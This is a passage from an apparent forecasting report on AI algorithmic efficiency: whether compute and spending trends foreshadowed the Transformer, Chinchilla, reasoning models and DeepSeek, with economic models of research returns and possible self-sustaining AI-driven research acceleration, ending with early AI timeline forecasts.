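The useful warning came from small experiments. Li and colleagues' smallest standard test takes 26 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, while the 7-billion-parameter version takes 3,700 chip-hours. Results from the small test would have given a good idea of how a new dataset would rank in the larger one. But the test could give this warning only after somebody had thought of using forum explanations as a model of good writing.

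## Whether input trends gave warning of past AI breakthroughs

Better filtering of web text surprised even specialists, but it is only one case. Four better-known advances allow a fuller check of how compute, data and spending were changing beforehand: the Transformer in 2017, Chinchilla's scaling rule in 2022, reasoning models in 2024, and the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025.

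The last column of the table shows how many years of ordinary progress each gain equals, using Ho and colleagues' main estimate that efficiency improves 2.7x a year. The DeepSeek row is a calculation from training costs, explained below.

| Advance | Efficiency gain | Range | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.2x | 3.3x to 45.7x (95% interval) | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.8) |
| Chinchilla's rule | 2x to 4x | Varies with model size, no interval | 0.7 to 1.4 |
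| Reasoning models | about 10x | 1x to 100x, no formal interval | 2.3 (0 to 4.6) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 2.7x | 1.8x to 4.5x, depending on a rival's undisclosed costs | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.5) |

### The Transformer

Before 2017 the best language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read a text one token at a time. The Transformer uses attention to process a whole passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

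To measure the gain, Ho and colleagues added a term to their equation that lets Transformers have a lower loss than other designs of the same size, training data and date. They fitted the equation to 103 Transformers and 127 other models and estimated that the Transformers' removable loss was 4.6% lower. Because loss falls slowly with scale, another design would need 7.2 times as much compute to make up the difference at 10²⁵ FLOP, or 6.6 times as much at 10²².

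An earlier comparison by Hernandez and Brown found a much larger gain. On English-to-French translation, the 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 design using 61 times less compute. But three years of ordinary progress at 2.7x a year would account for about 20x of that, leaving roughly 3x for the Transformer, near the bottom of Ho and colleagues' interval. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's gain grows with scale and reaches 77x at 2017 compute levels. The Transformer was therefore worth between one and four years of progress, and the estimates differ mostly because the studies measured the gain differently.

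Nothing in the compute trend pointed to the Transformer. Training compute had been doubling about every six months since the start of deep learning. It rose sharply in 2018 and 2019, but that was after the Transformer was introduced. Ho and colleagues suggest that the new design may have given developers a productive way to use more compute, in which case the breakthrough caused some of the later growth in inputs.

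The efficiency record wouldn't have helped much either. When Ho and colleagues refitted their equation without any Transformers, they still estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.8 months, but the uncertainty interval was wide enough to include declining efficiency. Nobody seems to have publicly forecast a new design with a gain this large.

### Chinchilla's rule

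Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Ho and colleagues calculated directly from the old and new scaling laws that correcting this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models at the time of their study. Epoch AI equates this to 8 to 16 months of progress.

DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and about four times as much text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gopher a score of 104.0 and Chinchilla 111.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. The best scores were then rising 8.3 points a year, so the 7-point difference equals about ten months of progress from compute and better methods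 combined. This comparison is weak evidence, because both scores have 90% intervals more than 25 points wide.

Here the inputs did contain a clue, in how developers split compute between model size and training text rather than in total compute. Developers published their models' sizes, which rose from 175 billion parameters in GPT-3 to 280 billion in Gopher and 530 billion in Megatron-Turing NLG, a model built by Microsoft and Nvidia. These figures showed that most of the extra compute was going into size. But this followed Kaplan's rule, the best available guide, so it looked like good practice. A sceptic could have listed the split as a possible source of savings, but would have needed many training runs to find out whether the savings were real.

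### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. The full o1 followed in December and did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on science and mathematics tests.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (August 2025), estimates how much extra pre-training compute would have raised test scores as much as reasoning did. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to find the compute that would have produced a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute used for the ordinary model. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the result was about 9x. Other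 tests and pairs of models gave results from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x.

Ho and Berg note that they had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Their curve also ignores other improvements in pre-training, which could make the estimate too low. The gain depends on the task, and about 10% of the tests they examined showed essentially no improvement. Tasks with little or no benefit included guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction.

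Reasoning models also use more compute to run. The comparison is clearest in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and switching on its extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer. Increasing pre-training compute tenfold instead would produce a model about 2.8 times as large under Chinchilla's rule, and each of its tokens would take about 2.8 times as much compute to generate. The reasoning model would therefore use roughly 7 to 21 times as much compute per answer as the larger model. It saves compute in training, but a company that answers enough questions could use up all of the savings.

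Total training compute gave no warning because post-training made up so little of it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. But when post-training is 1% of the total, tripling it raises the total by only 2%, far less than the error in most compute estimates.

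Spending gave a slightly better hint. According to media reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, not for final training runs or for answering users. This suggested that the company expected to find something worth the money, but it didn't tell people outside OpenAI that the breakthrough would be in reasoning.

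### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model, on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. The company reported that V3's final training run took 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. After R1 came out, Nvidia's share price fell about 17%.

Many commentators took the low cost as a break with the past. According to Allen, a policy analyst who testified to the US House science committee, they claimed that American export controls on chips had failed and that powerful AI doesn't need huge numbers of advanced chips. He sees some merit in parts of the first claim but rejects the second. He points out that the $5.576 million leaves out the hundreds of experiments that came before the final run.

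In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei argues that DeepSeek-V3's low training cost was expected from the existing trend. He guesses that the cost of training a model of fixed quality falls about 4x a year. American models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were nearly a year older, so matching them should have cost 3 to 4 times less by then. He also judges V3 to be worse than those models, which he says accounts for another factor of 2 in cost. A training cost about 8 times lower would therefore have been normal, and he calls DeepSeek's "on-trend at best".

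Amodei says only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, it cost 5.4 times as much as V3. Dividing by 2 to account for V3's lower quality gives an efficiency gain of 2.7x. The range in the table comes from using $20 million and $50 million instead.

His argument depends on two more judgements, one of which is the factor of 2. V3 scores 133.1 on the Epoch AI index, against 130.0 for the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 129.4 for the last 2024 version of GPT-4o. Both of those scores fall within V3's 90% interval of 128.6 to 135.6, so V3 may not have been better, but the index doesn't support treating it as worse. Without the factor of 2, V3's 5.4x saving would be ahead of a 4x-a-year trend by less than three months.

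The result also depends on the trend V3 is compared with. Amodei notes that his team's 2020 estimate of algorithmic progress was only 1.68x a year. At that rate, a gain of 2.7x in about a year would have put V3 almost a year ahead. He has some evidence for a faster trend, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price and did better on almost all tests. But price also depends on profit margins, and Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls. His conclusion is still more plausible than the commentators', because even the least favourable of these assumptions puts V3 about a year ahead of trend rather than many years.

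R1 was even less of a break in capability. It scored 139.7 on the index, about 3 points below o1, and the trend line for the best reasoning models had passed that level two months earlier, in mid-November. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objects that Amodei ignores R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first training on worked examples. The team behind the ARC-AGI tests considered R1-Zero more important than R1. Outsiders can't tell whether the large American companies already knew that this training method would work.

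DeepSeek's inputs gave warning that it could compete. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that the company ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and suggests that its efficiency may be partly due to the computing power it had before the export controls. Amodei cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 newer chips, worth about $1 billion, or roughly 180 times the cost of V3's final training run. He guesses that this stock was within a factor of 2 or 3 of those held by the leading American AI companies.

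It is less clear whether a shortage of chips helped cause DeepSeek's gains. If it did, the export controls would have been a warning. RAND quotes the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as calling the chip embargo its main constraint, while Amodei denies that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that people who were surprised by DeepSeek hadn't been following the steady fall in costs. He may be right, but he said so after the event. A forecaster who extrapolated that fall could have predicted that a model about as cheap as V3 would appear around the end of 2024, but not which company would build it.

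### Faster progress without much more compute

A recent speed-up in capability is a harder test for input trends because it lasted well beyond a single release. Epoch AI took the best index score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines. In the best fit, the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3.1x. The fit uses only 17 record-setting models, and Epoch AI did not compare it with a smoothly accelerating curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dates an acceleration to the same month, but the index grew out of that paper, so the two results aren't independent.

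April 2024 is early for reasoning models to have caused the change. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post about time horizons, raises this objection because the faster trend in METR's data seems to start in February or March 2024 and includes some models that don't reason at length.

The way the lines were fitted could explain the early date. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to ordinary models and reasoning models. The best ordinary models improved by 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Because the gap grows by 8 points a year, the lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024, if the reasoning line is extended backwards. A method that requires the lines to meet will therefore tend to show a jump in September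 as a change of slope in the spring.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures jumped once and then grew two to three times as fast as before, though several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted the data well. The fourth measure, based on a set of programming tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the speed-up may be smaller in other kinds of work.

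In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than 3 times its training compute, which is growth of under 1.6x a year. The largest training runs still grew 5x a year, but the largest models were no longer always the best. A forecaster who followed the compute behind the best models would have expected progress in capability to slow down at a time when it was speeding up.

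The clearest example is GPT-5, which broke OpenAI's pattern of hundredfold increases in compute. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Instead, Epoch AI estimates that it probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150.0. GPT-5's score is almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models, although that line was fitted partly to GPT-5.

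Epoch AI uses a rough example to explain why OpenAI applied its new post-training methods to a model smaller than GPT-4.5. If a model like GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the new methods could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the total cost. Applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and more good post-training data than OpenAI had time to produce, with competitors such as Anthropic ahead in coding. Epoch AI expected the saving in compute to be temporary. Compute for reasoning training was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, so if it began at 1% of pre-training compute, it could match pre-training within eight months and would then be as expensive to scale as the rest of training.

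OpenAI's research budget would have misled forecasters less than its final training runs. Its spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Forecasters who track only final training runs miss the growing spending on the search for better methods.

### When a score jumps and efficiency doesn't

Test scores can also make progress look far more sudden than it was. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, the best score by a leading AI model when the test launched in March 2026 was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On the standard setup the foundation uses for every company's model, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September, 125 times the best score at launch less than six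 months before.

The capabilities index shows nothing comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 and Claude Opus 5, released five and a half months later, scores 161.6. That is a gain of about 14 points a year, the usual rate for reasoning models. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted before GPT-6 Astra came out, gives a score of 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch AI later scored Astra at 167.

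A steady improvement in ability can produce a jump like this when a task has many steps. Suppose a model must get ten steps right in a row. If it gets each step right 59% of the time, it completes the task 0.5% of the time. If that 59% rises to 95.4%, it completes the task 62% of the time. Cutting the error rate on each step about ninefold has raised the score on the whole task more than a hundredfold. ARC Prize doesn't score its test this way, so this is only an illustration, but many tests have a similar threshold.

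The software around a model also affects its score. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9%, 37 points higher, with a different setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. The model and its training compute were the same in both cases, so none of the gain came from more efficient training.

The steady index doesn't show that efficiency was steady too, since a jump in efficiency could coincide with slower growth in compute.

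### A base rate from three gains

If input trends don't identify the next breakthrough, a forecaster can at least count the past ones. Three of the four cases could count as gains of 3x or more: the Transformer, Chinchilla's rule and reasoning models. They arrived in the 13 years from 2012 to 2024, an average of 3/13 ≈ 0.23 a year. If such gains come independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in the next two years is

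1 − e^(−2 × 3/13) ≈ 37%

Three events are very little evidence about a rate. The exact 95% interval for the true average runs from 0.62 to 8.77 events in 13 years. With an average of 0.62, three or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and with 8.77, three or fewer would be equally rare. The formula gives chances of about 9% and 74% for these two averages. AI Impacts' much lower rate for other technologies can't narrow this range, because that rate is for jumps worth a century or more of progress.

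Even this interval assumes that somebody defined the events in advance and then counted them. In fact, people choose these three because they turned out to be important. Small changes to the list or the period move the answer a long way:

| Count | Chance of another within two years |
|---|---|
| Three gains in 13 years | 37% |
| Leave out Chinchilla's rule, whose 2x to 4x may fall short | 26% |
| Add mixture of experts, at 7x or more in large runs | 46% |
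| Stop at the end of 2023, before reasoning models | 28% |

The last row shows a common problem. People are most likely to start counting breakthroughs just after one has happened, so the period they count tends to end with an extra one.

The three figures also measure different things. The Transformer's comes from the losses of many finished models, the one for Chinchilla's rule from two formulas, and the one for reasoning models from test scores. Only the last includes a benefit from using more compute to answer each question. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ho and Berg found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain, which would split 10x into roughly 3.2x for each. If only the part from training counts, reasoning models barely pass the threshold, and they wouldn't pass it on a test of fiction writing.

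The rate may also have changed, since AI research now involves far more people and computers than it did in 2012. Companies don't have to publish what they find, so if Amodei is right that they occasionally discover 10x gains, some may never have appeared on any public list. The true rate could then be well above three in 13 years.

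## Models in which research effort and compute produce efficiency

Efficiency gains may come from the growing number of researchers and computers. If so, forecasters could predict efficiency from payrolls and chip purchases instead of extrapolating from past efficiency. Economists who study innovation have an equation for this relationship, which growth accounting lacks.

### The idea production function

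The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard version in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(growth rate of A) = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is efficiency and I is research input, for example the number of researchers. The other symbols are constants:

- θ sets the overall speed of progress.
- λ measures how much faster progress goes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, it raises the speed only 1.4x, because people duplicate one another's work.
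- β measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. (This β is unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law.)

Suppose research input grows at a steady rate. The extra researchers speed up progress while the growing difficulty slows it down, and efficiency growth eventually settles at the rate where the two effects cancel:

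gA = (λ/β) · gI = r · gI

Economists call r the returns to research effort. On this steady path, doubling all the research effort ever made multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

The last column of the table assumes that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, that λ is 1, and that doubling efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. It also assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

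| r | Gain from doubling cumulative effort | Efficiency growth if effort grows 3x a year | Months for each successive doubling once AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 1.7x a year | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 2x | 3x a year | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 4x | 9x a year | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

With r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much effort as the one before, but there are twice as many automated researchers, so it takes 29% less time. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort and therefore twice as long as the one before. Without more chips or people, progress therefore accelerates only if r is above 1. At r = 2, the doubling times add up to 41 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. Some limit that the equation leaves out would have to take effect before then.

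While humans do the research, an r above 1 has no such effect. It only means that efficiency grows faster than research effort.

### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for the American economy and for five kinds of software. For the economy, they measured research input as research spending divided by researchers' wages. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, they used the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. For the other four kinds of software, they used the number of people who published papers on the subject.

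| Field | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if research has any positive effect |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90% interval) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

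Each of the last four estimates combines a single average rate of improvement with deliberately vague starting assumptions. Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1, and the rate of improvement used to calculate it is a rough inference. Erdil and colleagues assumed that efficiency doubled every two years, like hardware, because the study they relied on found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

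The choice of research input can also move an estimate of r across the threshold of 1. Efficiency in computer vision doubled about every nine months, while the number of authors grew about 1.9x a year. Dividing the logarithm of annual efficiency growth by the logarithm of annual author growth gives an r of 1.45. If the true research input included computing power for experiments and grew 3x a year, r would be 0.84.

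A more basic problem with the American data is that research input and productivity both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. Sixty-six years of such data are about as useful for estimating λ and β separately as three years of independent data. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that research input had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Forecasters had the same difficulty telling Wright's law from Moore's law, because production had risen steadily over time.

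In Stockfish's record, research input and efficiency moved together much less closely, so the separate effect of research input is easier to see, and it was statistically significant (p = 0.004). When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the record, including research input made the remaining 20% about 16 times as probable. This is the study's best evidence that input data improve a forecast of efficiency, but it isn't strong. Developers may have run more tests because the program was improving quickly. Simply dividing growth rates would have been misleading here, giving an r of 2.4 instead of 0.83.

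### How much compute innovations need

Computing power belongs in the equation because AI researchers need it to test ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each, it estimates the number of operations used in the original experiments and the speed of the hardware. The original Transformer experiments, for example, ran on eight chips with a combined speed less than a tenth that of one H100.

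Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers didn't have to train a model to validate them. For the rest, the compute used in experiments grew 2.53x a year (95% interval 1.86x to 3.38x). Hardware price-performance improved only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Researchers may use whatever chips they have, so the trend doesn't prove that innovations need more compute. Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible if compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

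That conclusion weights every innovation equally, although a few probably supplied most of the gain. The catalogue also leaves out failed experiments, the earlier work each innovation built on, later tests at larger scale and anything companies kept secret. Barnett expects limits to matter more over time. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

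### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues go further and treat experiment compute as the only research input. On the steady path, efficiency then grows at r times the growth rate of experiment compute, gE. Substituting this into their equation for the time horizon gives

gY = ε · (gC + r · gE)

If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows at a rate proportional to it. A slowdown in compute growth therefore reduces progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

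Suppose again that the time horizon doubles every seven months, with compute growing 4.5x a year and efficiency 3x. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, compute grows 2.1x a year. Efficiency growth falls to 1.7x a year, and the time horizon takes 14 months to double. If efficiency had kept growing 3x a year, the doubling would have taken about 10 months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI systems then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. The delay for an 80% success rate is longer, at seven years, because systems reach that level later and more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown.

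The projection would hold even if researchers mattered too, as long as growth in their number slowed along with growth in compute. But by design it excludes the possibility that automated researchers could compensate for a lack of chips. Whitfill and colleagues' measurements on Llama and Qwen models support the link between training compute and the time horizon, which other models of research share, but they don't test whether automated researchers could compensate in this way.

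### Whether labour can replace experiments

As with Soviet capital and labour, the elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. Suppose the two start with equal weight in research, and AI then raises research labour 100-fold while experiment compute stays fixed. Total research input rises 30x if σ is 2, 10x if σ is 1, and only 2x if σ is 0.5. At σ = 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double research input.

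Nobody has a good estimate of σ. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but got inconclusive results. Barnett's catalogue is also hard to interpret. The innovations that took little compute suggest that clever researchers can manage without much of it, but somebody with more compute may have had to check whether their ideas worked at scale.

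Anson Ho and Whitfill called for a more direct approach in an Epoch AI essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Using AI agents as the labour would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, though their answers would only be opinions.

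Researchers disagree about the limits too. Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and data in 5. Some interviewees saw the compute limit as an engineering problem that companies could overcome, while others saw it as a physical barrier. Both optimists and sceptics often expected AI to have more trouble choosing good ideas than carrying out experiments.

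If people still have to do part of the work, they can become the constraint. Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency, which supplies more automated labour from the same chips, from capability, which raises the share of research tasks that AI can do. In his model, total research capacity can never exceed

L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is human research labour, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90% of tasks, the ceiling is 100 times what people could do alone, however many AI systems the company runs. At 50% of tasks, it is only four times. Greater capability raises the ceiling, but research approaches it only if there is enough compute and efficiency to run the automated researchers.

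Progress may also grow more slowly than the number of researchers. Stockfish's estimated λ is 0.39, so 100 times as much research input would make progress only about six times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the stronger claim that new insights have to come one after another and extra AI agents don't speed them up at all. Faster agents would still help, since an agent that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in under four days. The claim about extra agents follows from the paper's model of research, not from a measurement of how researchers find new designs, and separate teams can at least try competing ideas at the same time.

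Even very fast researchers may have to wait for experiments to finish. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers a minimum time for each improvement. In the example with r = 2, the doubling time falls from 12 months to about 3 months by the fifth doubling. If 3 months were the minimum, progress would stop accelerating there, and efficiency would keep growing 16x a year until it approached some other limit.

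### Whether the feedback is self-sustaining yet

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up their own progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(returns to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

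The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first quantity is set at 1 because efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about 3x a year. The third quantity is about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency, based on how the index rises with training compute. The condition is therefore met if one extra index point raises research effort by about 15%.

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, and the benefit of AI to programmers was still doubtful. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only one part of research, so the true contribution was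 probably smaller.

The answer is the same if efficiency has grown 10x a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess. Returns to research would then be about 2.1. But if compute grows 5x a year and the index rises 15 points a year, each 2.7-fold rise in effective compute would add only 3.8 points. The threshold would be about 12%, still above 9%.

The recent rate could be higher than the average, though. If the first eight points had raised productivity only 1.2x and the next eight had produced the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent rate would be 15% a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

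They cite several other measures from the companies, all self-reported:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

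These figures show that companies use AI far more in research, but not how much faster efficiency is improving. More lines of code don't necessarily mean better methods. OpenAI's share must have started below 1% to grow 100-fold. To estimate the effect on efficiency, outsiders would need to know what companies spend on staff, experiments and running automated researchers, and how much training compute they use for each new model.

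Cunningham and colleagues also expect spurts, because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute, eliminating nearly all the compute used by one can at most double overall efficiency. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's computing power can likewise at most double its efficiency. Outsiders could mistake such a spurt for the start of a lasting acceleration. If some new methods work only in larger training runs, automated research could also produce gains that companies can't use until they have more compute.

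### When efficiency raises spending

Efficiency can also affect inputs. Many commentators expected DeepSeek's low training costs to reduce spending on chips. Epoch AI argues that the effect depends on how easily customers substitute AI for other goods and services. Suppose efficiency gains cut the price of AI services by two-thirds while AI is still a small part of the economy. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, customers buy nine times as much and total spending triples. If it is 0.5, they buy only 1.7 times as much and spending falls by 42%.

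The cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computing rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, but its share then declined even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that markets became saturated. It expects AI to avoid this if it can replace workers, because pay makes up about 60% of GDP, roughly 100 times the share spent on computing hardware when its essay appeared.

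Epoch AI also points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while efficiency was improving. Efficiency gains therefore don't always reduce spending, though they may not have caused the increase. They are most likely to increase spending when they improve the largest models, because a bigger training run then becomes more valuable.

Efficiency and its inputs influence each other, which makes input trends harder to use in forecasts. A forecaster who extrapolates spending may already be assuming future efficiency gains, because investors would buy fewer chips if they expected methods to stagnate. Forecasters also can't tell from a correlation between compute and efficiency which one came first.

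Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that developers need repeated efficiency gains to keep scaling. With the scaling exponent in Lu's example, 0.063, halving the removable loss takes about 60,000 times as much compute. If a developer used the same physical resources every year, ten years of accumulated compute would cut the removable loss by 14% with no efficiency gains, and by 31% if efficiency doubled every 16 months. These doublings combine gains from better chips with gains from better methods.

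Larger budgets can also pay for scaling, as they have in recent years, so scaling requires repeated efficiency doublings only once budgets stop growing fast enough. Researchers may also fail to find better methods when they need them. Lu compares the situation to Moore's law, which helped chip makers organise their investment around an expected rate of progress. Such an expectation could keep the average rate fairly steady as long as improvements remain possible.

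### Jumps in the equation

These models can forecast an average rate of efficiency growth and the conditions under which it would accelerate, but not when a particular discovery will happen. Stockfish's efficiency, for example, jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues allowed for jumps by replacing the usual bell curve with distributions in which large upward shocks are more common. Even then, simulations from the fitted model rarely produced a jump like the one in 2020.

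For the test on later data, the split was deliberately chosen so that the 2020 jump fell in the earlier part, which was used for fitting. Without the jump, the fitted shocks were close to normally distributed. The number of tests helped explain Stockfish's average progress, but a forecaster who had fitted the model before 2020 would have had almost no warning of the neural network's effect.

If large efficiency gains arrive at a rate proportional to research input, and the base rate is three in 13 years, suddenly doubling that input would raise the chance of one within two years from 37% to 60%. The increase would fade as further improvements became harder to find. When research input grows steadily, the extra effort only offsets the growing difficulty, so gains of a given size should arrive about as often as before. Having many more AI researchers than in 2012 is therefore not enough reason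 to expect more frequent large gains, unless research input is also growing faster than it used to.

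## Forecasts from compute compared with what happened

Several published forecasts that date the arrival of advanced AI depend on an assumed rate of efficiency growth, and enough time has passed to check some of those rates. The earliest forecasts considered only hardware. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used studies of the retina to estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, then extended the trend in computer speeds to predict human-level AI around 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, grants in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that Moravec got the hardware almost exactly right, since computers reached that speed in 2008. Human-level AI did not arrive around 2010 as Moravec had predicted. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in 1999 Moravec moved his date to 2040, and around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same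 method to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s.

Both men assumed, without saying so, that once computers were as fast as a brain, programmers would know how to use that speed about as well as a brain does. Moravec also left out the compute needed for training. A later estimate put this at around 10³³ FLOP for a brain-sized network, which would take his 2010 machine about 3 trillion years.

### Biological Anchors

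That estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), better known as Biological Anchors. Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked when somebody could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

*Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, explains how Cotra estimated the size of a model comparable to the brain. She started from an estimate that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second (plausibly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷). She assumed that engineers would do ten times worse than evolution, so a comparable AI model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. At about 10 operations per parameter, that model would have 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3.

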